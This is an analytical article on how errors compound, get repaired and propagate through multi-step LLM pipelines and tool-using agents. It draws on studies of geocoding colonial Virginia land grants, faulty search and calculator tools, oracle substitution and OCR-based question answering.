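If every stage has to be right and the stages fail independently, their reliabilities multiply. Three stages that are each right 90% of the time give a correct result 0.9³ = 73% of the time. With t steps of equal accuracy p, the chance of a flawless run is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level S:

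H = ln(S) / ln(p)

A chain with a 50% chance of success can have 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and 693 if each is 99.9% accurate. When steps are already very reliable, a small improvement in their accuracy can therefore allow a much longer chain.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nothing corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant by asking models to keep a running total of numbers from a dictionary in the prompt. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they ran, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. When the researchers put wrong totals into a model's earlier turns, the model made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

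Independence can fail in the other direction too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%. If the same coin toss decides both, the true figure is 50%, and if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is 0%. In general, for success rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ,

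P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracies at each of the first 20 steps in ALFWorld predicts that 49.0% of runs will contain no wrong step. The measured figure was 62.2%, because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

Multiplying step accuracies can overestimate or underestimate a chain's success rate, depending on which accuracies are used. Using first-step accuracy for every step gives an overestimate if the model gets worse as it goes along. Using the average accuracy at each step gives an underestimate if failures cluster. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the general point that errors in text generation are not independent, because a model can look back at everything it has written.

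Repair is a bigger departure, because then a wrong stage no longer means a wrong result. Let q be the chance that the value is right after one stage, h the chance that the next stage spoils a right value, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Then

q_next = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)r

Suppose each stage makes a right value wrong with probability h = 5% and corrects a wrong value with probability r = 25%. A value that starts out right then has an 83% chance of being right after 20 stages, and further stages hardly change that. Without repair, the chance would be 0.95²⁰ = 36% and would keep falling with each stage.

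Later steps in real pipelines sometimes correct earlier errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with that proposal in view, and a critic reviews the result. The study ran eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions. The published results add up to 901 wrong planner answers in 5,384 runs, but only about 690 wrong final answers. If the accuracies of the steps simply multiplied, the final answer could never be right more often than the planner.

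### Errors that change form

A later stage must notice an error to repair it, and this can become harder as a value changes form. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, a researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. The later agents had no access to the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions just after the first stage, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

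They then ran two detectors on the output of every stage. GPT-4o, which did not have the correct figures, found 72.0% of the errors after the researcher, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. The share found by a program that compared numbers with the source figures also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%, so the decline was not just a weakness of GPT-4o. Neither detector found 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final output.

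The cost-of-sales example shows why. Anyone with the filing can look up the $71.2 billion figure. Checking "rose 8.3%" requires a second figure and a calculation, and a phrase like "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to check.

Some of the 82 errors may have disappeared, since a detector cannot find a figure that the writer left out. In a second version of the pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, 39.3% of the injected errors were gone by the final report. The 23.7% may therefore overstate how many undetected errors a reader would see.

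Singh and Pawar model the process as a chain of four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. The chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one, which makes this a Markov process. To estimate these chances, they placed a number-matching check, or gate, after each of the first three agents in the Gemini pipeline. The gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Multiplying gives

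0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

as the share of errors that should survive. The measured share was 16.2%, compared with 60.7% when there were no gates. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding, unit conversions and changes in number format.

The other results suggest that the gates, like the ten anchors with a shared error, were far from independent. Independent gates with these miss rates would together have caught 89.4% of the errors. These gates caught 76.9%, hardly more than the 75.4% that the first gate caught alone. Most errors that got past the first gate also got past the other two, perhaps because the same matching program mishandled the same number formats each time.

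The third gate's 89.3% miss rate is weak evidence that errors become nearly impossible to catch once they are in a narrative. Judging by the confidence intervals, the miss rates count all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared. When gates were in use, only 24.6% of the errors were still present in the writer's output, and the third gate flagged 10.7%. If it flagged only errors that were still present, it caught more than two-fifths of them.

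Singh and Pawar also tried a single check after the last agent, which left survival at 58.4%. They concluded that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the final check could only flag errors, while the gates passed corrections to the next agent, so the comparison changed both the timing and the ability to correct.

### Whether early or late errors do more harm

Barrak reports that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with the planner, but does not give the exact share. It can be estimated from the paper's other results. Executors and critics spoiled a correct answer at rates between 0.25% and 1.90%, which amounts to about 80 runs at most. The planner would then account for roughly nine in ten of the 690 failures.

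Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They changed a number in one step of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem and had Qwen2.5 7B continue from there. In four-step solutions, accuracy fell by 14.64 percentage points when the error was in step 2, by 29.56 in step 3 and by 51.69 in step 4.

Both can hold because they measure different things. The share of runs that fail because of an error at a given stage is

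(how often errors start there) × (how often nothing later repairs them)

Barrak's result reflects the whole product, but Zhang and colleagues' result reflects only the second factor because they put exactly one error into each solution. Little or nothing after the last step can repair an error made there, but such errors may still be rare.

Barrak's own runs fit both findings. About 70% to 75% of the planner's 901 errors led to a wrong final answer. Every critic error did, because no agent came after the critic. But critics changed only about 50 correct answers to wrong ones, so the planner accounted for far more failures.

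Neither result is very secure. Barrak's rule attributes a failure to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. If a question is so hard that all three agents would get it wrong on their own, the rule attributes the failure to the planner only because it goes first. Zhang and colleagues tested position with one small model, and an appendix to their paper gives different results for the same kind of numeric error. The drops there are 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for steps 2, 3 and 4, and on those figures position hardly matters. The appendix still shows late errors doing more harm when an operator is replaced, such as a plus with a minus, but the paper does not explain why its results for numeric errors differ.

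The information available to later stages probably matters more than an error's position alone. Qwen2.5 7B still had the original problem in its prompt, so it could detect that an early number didn't fit. Barrak's executor and critic also received the question. Singh and Pawar's reviewer received only the report, so an early error could look consistent with the rest of it.

The number of steps left after an error also matters. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, an agent had at most 50 steps. After its first wrong step, Qwen3.5-9B got back to being as few steps from completion as before the error in 60% of runs, but it completed the task in only 10%. When the first error came early, the completion rate was 3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Since they didn't inject these errors, harder tasks may instead have caused both the early mistakes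 and the failures.

### Passing uncertainty along with the value

A later stage could weigh a value better if it knew how uncertain the value was. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, propose a simple sum for a model that uses one tool:

total uncertainty ≈ H(answer | tool return, question) + H(tool return | tool call)

H is entropy, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. The first term is the model's uncertainty given the tool return, and the second is the tool's uncertainty. The approximation assumes that the answer depends heavily on the tool return and that the tool's uncertainty is known. For a geocoder that assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two places, the second term is 0.72 bits. If the geocoder returns only the more likely place, the model doesn't receive these probabilities.

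Other methods track uncertainty over many steps. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by its context, while UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at the current step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) extends the idea to agents that receive messages from several others, where an output can look confident when judged alone but depend on a bad input. Lin and colleagues also describe a network model that estimates which stage of a pipeline is probably at fault.

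A single uncertainty score can tell the next stage to be careful, but it doesn't say what the alternatives were. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, therefore pass on a list of candidate answers with a weight for each, plus some of the model's internal representation of them. When new evidence arrives, the basic update is

new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from new evidence] × exp(ρ)

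where α sets how much the new evidence counts and ρ, which here is not a correlation, is a learned adjustment for each candidate. Suppose a geocoder gives Paris, France, a weight of 0.6 and Paris, Texas, 0.4, and a later document that mentions Lamar County supports Texas by 0.95 to 0.05. With α = 0.5 and no further adjustment, Texas moves ahead, at 0.675 to 0.325. A pipeline that had passed on only the French coordinates would have had nothing to revise.

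Shi and colleagues compared LProp with SAUP, UProp and two other methods on four question sets and two small models. LProp had the most accurate answers in all eight combinations of question set and model, and was also the best at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, it ranked a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the next best method. These tests supplied evidence as text, so they don't show how LProp would handle a faulty tool.

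All these methods depend on a useful estimate of uncertainty at the start. In ALFWorld, the average confidence of the two open models that Lin and colleagues tested was about 85% at the step where they made their first mistake. Proxy values are even harder to catch with these methods, because there can be almost no uncertainty about where Brazil's centre is or whether the model copied the geocoder's number correctly. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy's sum of uncertainties would then be almost zero, even when the model gives that centre as the border.

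## Comparing a model with and without the tool

Suppose a model scores 80% with correct tool returns and 50% with faulty ones. The 30-point gap shows that the faults do harm, but deciding whether the tool is worth having also requires a control run without it. If the model scores 40% with no tool, even the faulty tool helps. If it scores 70%, a developer who can't prevent the faults would do better to remove the tool.

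Masis and O'Connor's Direct set-up was such a control. Compared with it, correct place centres reduced Llama 70B's distance error but increased Llama 405B's. A study of colonial land records made the same kind of comparison with a real geocoder.

### Land grants in colonial Virginia

Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for geolocating colonial Virginia land grants*, asked models to locate land that settlers received between 1695 and 1732. The records describe each tract by its streams, paths and neighbours, without coordinates. William Williams, for example, received 400 acres in 1703 on the south side of "the main Black Water Swamp".

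Mioduski selected 125 records at random and matched 43 of them to outlines drawn by One Shared Story, a non-profit history project. The centre of each outline served as the correct answer. The centre is a good proxy for the location of a tract this small, since 400 acres is only 1.6 square kilometres.

Without the tool, a model received the record and replied with coordinates. With it, the model could query Google's geocoder, limited to Virginia and adjoining counties, and could call a second tool that averaged two or more points. Two models completed both versions:

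| Model | Mean error in km (95% interval) | Median error (km) | Grants within 5 km | Grants within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 28.5 (22.7–35.1) | 25.4 | 2 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 with geocoder | 37.2 (30.1–45.0) | 34.2 | 6 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| o4-mini alone | 41.6 (33.8–50.1) | 27.4 | 0 of 43 | 16 of 43 |
| o4-mini with geocoder | 37.6 (30.9–45.0) | 33.6 | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

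GPT-4.1's mean error rose by 8.7 km with the geocoder, while o4-mini's fell by 4.0 km. For both models, the confidence intervals with and without the tool overlap, but the effect could still be real. Both versions used the same 43 grants, so a grant-by-grant comparison could detect a smaller difference, but Mioduski doesn't report that comparison for the tool. If the two sets of errors are treated as independent, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −1 to 18 km for GPT-4.1's change and −15 to 7 km for o4-mini's. The geocoder therefore probably hurt GPT-4.1, but it could have either helped or hurt o4-mini.

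Another result in the study weakens the case against the geocoder. Mioduski also ran GPT-4.1 without the tool at four other temperature settings, and its mean error ranged from 31.7 to 34 km, always higher than the 28.5 km in the main comparison. Compared with those runs, the geocoder increased GPT-4.1's mean error by only 3 to 6 km.

The geocoder changed the spread of errors more clearly than it changed the averages. Both models placed more grants within 5 km and fewer within 25 km. Copying the geocoder's output would produce this pattern, because a good lookup is nearly exact but a bad one can be anywhere in the state. It also explains how o4-mini's mean error could fall while its median error rose.

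The geocoder made o4-mini and GPT-4.1 almost equally accurate, reducing the gap between their mean errors from 13 km to 0.4 km. It therefore matters that Mioduski dropped o3 from the final tool test, since o3 was the most accurate model without the tool, with a mean error of 23.4 km and a median of 14.3 km. Mioduski's stated reason is that the models' outputs in development runs were "largely identical", because the geocoder always gives the same result for the same query. But the models wrote their own queries, and o4-mini made 3.8 lookups per grant, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

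If o3's answers matched the others', its mean error with the geocoder would have been about 37 km, roughly 14 km worse than without it. This would be the largest loss of accuracy in the study, but the estimate relies on a remark about development runs. Using the extra calls on o3 itself worked better, since combining five of its answers without the tool reduced the mean error to 19.2 km.

### Where the geocoder's errors came from

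Mioduski illustrates the geocoder's effect with two grants. For Lewis Green's grant, the error was 9 km with o3 alone and 1.5 km with GPT-4.1 and the geocoder, so the model changed as well as the tool. For Grant 19, a spurious hit early in the search put the tool-assisted answer far from the tract, while the models without the tool stayed reasonably close.

For comparison, Mioduski also ran an older geoparser that doesn't use a large language model, and it made an even larger error. It extracted "St. Paul" from a reference to St. Paul's Parish, and a gazetteer matched this to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km from the parish. Limiting the search to Virginia didn't prevent the error because the town is also in Virginia. One such error adds 9 km to the mean error over 43 grants.

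Mioduski suggests that the language models often kept such errors in their answers by averaging a wrong point with other flawed ones, but the call records contain too few averaging calls to explain most cases. GPT-4.1 made about one averaging call for every eight lookups, or 0.25 per grant, and never more than one for the same grant. It therefore averaged points for about 11 of the 43 grants, and o4-mini did so for about seven. If GPT-4.1's 11 grants accounted for its whole 8.7 km increase, their errors would have grown by an average of 34 km each.

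On a flat map, averaging two bad points is no worse, on average, than picking one of them at random, because the midpoint is never further from the target than the average of the two points' distances from it. Averaging does harm mainly when one of the points was good.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 copied the result of a single lookup. Its median number of lookups was one, and the first lookup supplied the final coordinates for about 31 of the 43 grants. Only 14 of its answers were within 25 km of the tract, so at least about 17 of those first results were more than 25 km away.

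The published record of o3's search for William Williams's land contains examples of bad lookups. When o3 asked for "Holloway Swamp, Sussex County, Virginia", the geocoder returned a point labelled "Sussex County, VA, USA", which o3 treated as the location of the swamp. Two other queries returned the centre of Virginia. For its final answer, o3 averaged the point for Prince George County with a point on a road called Blackwater Drive. The points are only 1.6 km apart, so averaging them moved the answer by less than a kilometre. The bigger problem was that o3 used a county and a road as proxies for a swamp, although the labels showed what each point was.

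Mioduski also tested a program that answered with the centre of the county named in the record, or the centre of Virginia if it found no county. Its mean error was 80.3 km, so county centres are poor estimates of where these tracts are.

The models also had little freedom to overrule the geocoder. Their instructions included "Never invent coordinates" and told them to take the answer from the tool's output. The no-tool prompt had no such rule. Reasoning effort also differed for o4-mini, which ran at medium effort without the tool and low effort with it. The results can help a historian choose between these two systems, but they don't show that the models would have relied too heavily on the geocoder if the prompt had let them overrule it.

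### Changing only the tool return

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompt, the available actions and the model settings the same throughout. Their agent could search a collection of Wikipedia pages, look something up within a page, or finish with an answer, and it had eight steps in total. They changed only what came back from the tool:

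- In the clean condition, the agent received the evidence it requested.
- In the no-feedback condition, the tool withheld all evidence, so the agent had to rely on its parametric knowledge.
- In the shuffled condition, the agent received paragraphs from other pages in the set supplied with the question.

The main tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, and FEVER, in which the model checks whether evidence supports a claim. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, not the area overlap used for map regions.

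| Test | Model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

Every model did best with clean returns, worse with none, and worst with shuffled returns. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with clean returns, 52.7 with none, and 2.8 with shuffled returns. Comparing only clean and shuffled returns would have shown the large drop, but not how well GPT-4o could do without any evidence.

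Zhang, Wan and colleagues then varied the test with Qwen2.5 7B, first improving the search tool so that it could return the exact supporting pages in the clean condition. The clean score rose to 54.9, but the no-feedback and shuffled scores hardly changed, at 22.6 and 4.8, so a weak search tool doesn't explain the result.

They also made the wrong evidence more plausible. HotpotQA pairs each question with some related pages that don't contain the answer, and in this test the search could return only those pages. The score was 9.5, better than with shuffled text but less than half the no-feedback score.

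In a third version, only the first search returned a misleading page, and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1 in this version, compared with 22.3 without evidence. One misleading page therefore did much less harm when the agent could still find good evidence afterwards.

A smaller test used a calculator and 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The faulty calculator shifted whole-number results by roughly 10% and gave the same wrong result whenever the model repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5 7B solved 83% of the problems with a working calculator, 52% with no feedback and 14% with the faulty calculator.

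The models may have scored lowest for reasons other than believing the false evidence. With shuffled returns, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so many runs may have ended before it gave an answer. On FEVER, Llama scored 3.1%, far below what guessing among the test's three standard labels would normally achieve, so it may often have given no verdict or said that there wasn't enough information. Saying there wasn't enough information would be a sensible response to irrelevant pages, but it would count as an error whenever the claim was true or false. These results show that bad returns can stop a model from using what it knows, but they don't show how often it adopts a wrong value.

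### Which no-tool control to use

In the no-feedback condition, the agent still has a tool and may waste steps on it. A developer could instead remove the tool and ask the model the question directly, which can reverse the conclusion about whether the tool helps.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K problems, most of which they had altered by adding distracting details or rewording. It solved:

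- 90.7% by reasoning in plain text
- 86.8% when it had to use a tool-calling format but had no tool
- 48.8% with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful
- 76.6% with a working calculator

Scores with the working calculator were 27.8 points higher than with the dummy but 14.1 points lower than with plain reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 problems with the working calculator that it had missed with the dummy, but it also solved 744 of those with plain reasoning.

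Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop from 86.8% to 48.8% to the overhead of calling tools. This probably overstates the overhead, because the calculator never returned anything useful. That makes it a faulty tool, and some of the lost accuracy may come from how the model responded to it.

The same question applies to the no-feedback scores of Zhang, Wan and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B answered 73 of 300 HotpotQA questions correctly when asked directly and 60 in the no-feedback loop, a fairly small difference. The difference could be much larger for the calculator. In the other study, Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model, solved 91.0% of the unaltered GSM8K problems by plain reasoning. If Qwen2.5 7B can do nearly as well, it would solve more problems by plain reasoning than the 83% it solved with a working calculator.

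The control that keeps the loop but withholds the evidence measures what the tool's results contribute. The control that also removes the loop tests whether the whole arrangement is worth building, given the overhead of calling the tool.

### How reliable the tool has to be

The three scores in the matched comparison also show how often a tool must work to be worth using. Let C be the score with clean returns, N the score with no feedback and B the score with bad returns. If a share p of runs is wholly clean and the rest are wholly bad, the average score with the tool is pC + (1 − p)B. This exceeds N when

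p > (N − B) / (C − B)

For Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, the break-even share is (22.3 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7) = 44%. For GPT-4o, it is (52.7 − 2.8) / (65.8 − 2.8) = 79%. The GPT-4o figure is less precise because it comes from 100 questions, compared with 300 for the other models.

| Model on HotpotQA | Gain from clean returns (C − N) | Loss from shuffled returns (N − B) | Break-even share of clean runs |
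|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 | 2.8 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7 | 11.1 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.5 | 17.6 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 49.9 | 79% |

A model that can already answer many of the questions has less to gain from a good tool and more to lose from a bad one. For GPT-4o, one shuffled run cancels the benefit of almost four clean runs, while for Llama 3.1 8B it takes about 13 shuffled runs to cancel the benefit of one clean run.

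This depends on bad returns reducing every model to about the same low score. If a knowledgeable model recognized bad returns and answered from memory, its score with bad returns (B) would equal its score without the tool (N), and the break-even share would be zero. GPT-4o knew much more than Qwen2.5 7B, but its score with shuffled returns was no better.

Newer models can have the same weakness. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult web-research questions, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. The researchers removed from the search collection every document that supported the correct answer. The average score was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with this depleted search, and all six models did worse with the search.

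Two of these models show the effect of prior knowledge particularly well. MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with normal search, 44.5% without tools and 8.0% with the depleted search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%, 20.4% and 7.0%. The break-even share is about 56% for MiniMax and 21% for DeepSeek, although the two perform almost equally well with a working search. These figures are rough because the normal and depleted searches used different set-ups and the no-tool scores came from direct questions rather than a matched loop.

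When a model already knows most of what a tool can supply, even a small risk of bad returns may outweigh the benefit. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a search tool raised Gemma 4's score on 250 questions about fusion research from 34.7 to 48.5, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to 63.9. If good returns raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.7 points and bad returns lowered it by 7, about 91% of returns would have to be good for the tool to break even. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) reports a similar pattern with two sets of tools. Both sets helped GPT-4o mini, but with the less reliable one, GPT-5 mini gained only about one point under one agent design and could do worse than with no tools under another.

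More capable models don't always gain less, though. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave models access to PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Many of the questions required calculations that the models couldn't do unaided. With the simulator, the five stronger models gained 15.0 to 41.5 points, and Claude Opus gained the most. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a weaker model on this test, lost 17.0 points, mainly because it often gave no answer when using the tool. The break-even share therefore rises with knowledge that overlaps with what the tool provides, not with general ability.

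### Persistent and occasional faults

The break-even calculation treats each run as either entirely clean or entirely bad, but a tool may fail on one call and work on the next. If each run makes three calls, calls fail independently, and a single bad return ruins the run, the tool would have to be right on about 92% of calls to keep 79% of runs clean.

However, one bad tool result doesn't always ruin a run. Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1 when only its first search was misleading, well above its no-feedback score. This suggests the tool would be worth using even if the first search were always misleading, so the 44% figure is probably much too strict for isolated faults.

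Another result from Zhang, Wan and colleagues fits poorly with this. In a separate test, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5 7B, while GPT-4o was much more resistant. The kind of wrong text may explain the difference, since the 39.1 came from a run in which the first result was a related page, but the researchers don't reconcile the two findings. They also don't report GPT-4o's score with plausible wrong pages, so the 79% figure depends entirely on shuffled text.

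Faults that persist for one kind of question are more realistic than faults that affect every query, because a search tool that always returned the wrong page, or a calculator that was always off by 10%, probably wouldn't stay in use for long. Google's geocoder, for example, can be reliable for modern addresses and still have no entry for a colonial swamp. When o3 changed "Holloway" to "Halloway", the geocoder still returned the centre of Virginia. A search tool also can't find a document that is missing from its collection, however the query is rephrased, so the depleted search in *LiveBrowseComp* is closer to real use than shuffled paragraphs.

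An overall success rate can hide faults like these. A geocoder might return a suitable result for 95% of requests but almost never for colonial land grants. Its success rate would be well above GPT-4o's break-even share overall but far below it for the grants, so a developer would need to measure the rate for each kind of question.

The calculation also assumes that bad returns are equally likely on questions the model could answer alone and on those it couldn't. If they mostly affect questions it couldn't answer, they do less harm and the break-even share falls. This may be true of obscure places. One of Mioduski's records, for John Pigg's land, begins at a path from William Rickett's house and then follows the lines of neighbouring properties. For records like this one, the median error was above 70 km both for language models and for programs that relied on a gazetteer, so a bad lookup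 could reduce accuracy only slightly.

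## Replacing an upstream stage with correct output

In oracle substitution, a researcher replaces a stage's output with the correct output. The resulting rise in the final score shows how many failures began at that stage or earlier. A no-tool control instead removes a tool to show how the model does without it.

### How oracle substitution works

Suppose a pipeline scans letters, looks up the sender's address with a geocoder and passes the coordinates to a language model, which answers questions about where the letters came from. The pipeline answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A researcher then replaces the scanner's text with a transcript that a person has checked, changes nothing else and reruns the same questions. If the score rises to 86, the scanner accounts for 16 of the 30 failures, and the other 14 would have happened even with correct text.

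In general, let A be the accuracy of the ordinary pipeline and A* its accuracy with correct output from one stage. Then

inherited share of failures = (A* − A) / (1 − A)

For the scanner, this is 0.16 / 0.30 = 53%.

The gain from replacing a stage's output with correct output is a net figure, because correct input can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, compared answers based on a speech recognizer's transcripts with answers based on the correct text. With the transcripts, answers were worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. The net loss was 7.1 percentage points, but the transcripts changed the result for 16.7% of questions.

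The gains from correcting stages one at a time may not add up to the gain from correcting them all together. The next table shows three pipelines that each start at 70 out of 100 and reach 100 when both stages are correct.

| Output corrected | Two lookups, both needed | Two lookups, either is enough | Scanner, then geocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First stage only | 80 | 100 | 86 |
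| Second stage only | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of the two separate gains | 20 | 60 | 46 |

To answer a question about the distance between two towns, a pipeline must look up both. If each lookup fails alone on 10 questions and both fail on another 10, there are 30 failures in total. Correcting one lookup fixes only the 10 questions where it alone failed, so the separate gains add up to 20. If a letter instead gives both a town and a postcode, and either is enough to identify the place, the pipeline fails only when both lookups fail. When that happens on 30 letters, correcting either lookup fixes all 30, so the gains add up to 60.

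In the pipeline with the scanner, correct coordinates also fix the failures caused by a misread address, so the geocoder's gain of 30 includes the scanner's 16. Correcting the scanner first and then the geocoder gives gains of 16 and 14, which add up to 30. But the split depends on which stage the researcher corrects first. In the pipeline that needs both lookups, correcting either one first removes 10 failures, and then correcting the other removes 20 more.

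### Correct answers to earlier steps in multimodal tasks

The same method works when one model carries out all the steps. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. They split ten tasks into 46 subtasks. To add up the dice in a picture, for example, a model has to find the dice, recognize their top faces, count the dots and add the numbers. Human annotators supplied the correct answer to every subtask.

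Thirty of the subtasks depend on earlier ones, which Hu and colleagues call prerequisites. They put these 30 to each model twice, once with no help and once with the correct answers to the prerequisites in the prompt. The averages over the 12 models were:

| Ability | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct prerequisites | Inherited failures | All failures | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
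| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 50% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 53% |

Cognitive subtasks, such as counting, adding and working out causes, had the highest failure rate, at 0.59, but 0.32 of that came from earlier steps. With correct prerequisites, they moved from last place to second. Spatial and temporal subtasks improved much less, so most of their failures arose in the subtask itself or in something the prerequisites didn't cover.

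Correct prerequisites also changed how the models ranked. On cognitive subtasks, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.59 to 0.48 without them, but both scored 0.84 with them. On perception subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 0.76 to 0.64 became a tie at 0.91. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B tied at 0.41 on temporal subtasks, but correct prerequisites raised Kimi to 0.59 and Qwen only to 0.48.

These results depend on where Hu and colleagues divided the tasks. Five of the nine cognitive subtasks are counting or addition, which become easy once the prompt identifies each object. A different division could leave more work in the last step and make cognition look weaker. The researchers don't claim that their lists of prerequisites are complete, although they applied the same inclusion rule to every category.

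The prompts paired each correct answer with its sub-question, which also shows the model how to break the task down. To test the effect of the sub-questions alone, Hu and colleagues gave them to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B without the answers. Average accuracy over all 30 subtasks rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.74 when the prompt also included the answers. On cognitive subtasks, the sub-questions could explain at most 0.06 of the 0.33 gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the correct answers.

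Even wrong answers to the prerequisites raised average accuracy on cognitive subtasks from 0.41 to 0.45, but they lowered it on perception subtasks from 0.59 to 0.45. So a gain after substitution doesn't always prove that the replaced value was wrong.

Correcting one prerequisite was often nearly as good as correcting all of them. The most useful one alone gave 84% of the full gain, though choosing it after seeing the results slightly inflates that figure. The most useful prerequisite was often not the one models were worst at. In the group of tasks with the most prerequisites (5.25 on average), correcting the most useful one gave 76% of the full gain, while correcting the one with the lowest accuracy gave only 36%. For example, when models had to put several camera views in chronological order, supplying the camera viewpoints alone raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, although models were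 least accurate on a different prerequisite.

The gains from correcting separate stages can be far from additive. When models counted notes in sheet music, supplying the correct answer to any one of the task's three prerequisites fixed 51% to 59% of the failures, which adds up to more than 150% across the three. But when the prompt gave wrong answers for the other two, correcting one fixed at most 2%.

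### Scanned text and question answering

Many companies answer questions about their documents with a longer pipeline. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns page images into text, a search step finds relevant passages, and a language model uses them to answer the question. The last two steps together are called retrieval-augmented generation.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, an early benchmark for pipelines that feed OCR output into retrieval-augmented generation, with 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions. Expert annotators corrected a commercial program's text to serve as the oracle. Even the best OCR system tested scored at least 14% below the corrected text.

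This doesn't show that OCR caused most of the failures. Even when language models received the right page in corrected text, their answers averaged only 43.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. The choice of questions also made a large effect more likely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues started with 15,317 candidate questions and removed those that a model could answer without the document and those that it often got wrong even with the correct evidence. Better OCR would have made little difference to either group.

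A newer benchmark, InduOCRBench, concentrates on difficult documents. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, chose 570 business documents and other scans, including very wide charts, historical books and tables that run over several pages. They passed the text from ten OCR systems through the same search step and had GPT-5 write the answers. They then compared PaddleOCR-VL, the most accurate of the ten on this benchmark, with human-checked text:

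| Document type | Change in share of evidence found (points) | Change in answer accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide pages | −21.7 | −21.9 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables across pages | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | −10.6 | −41.2 |

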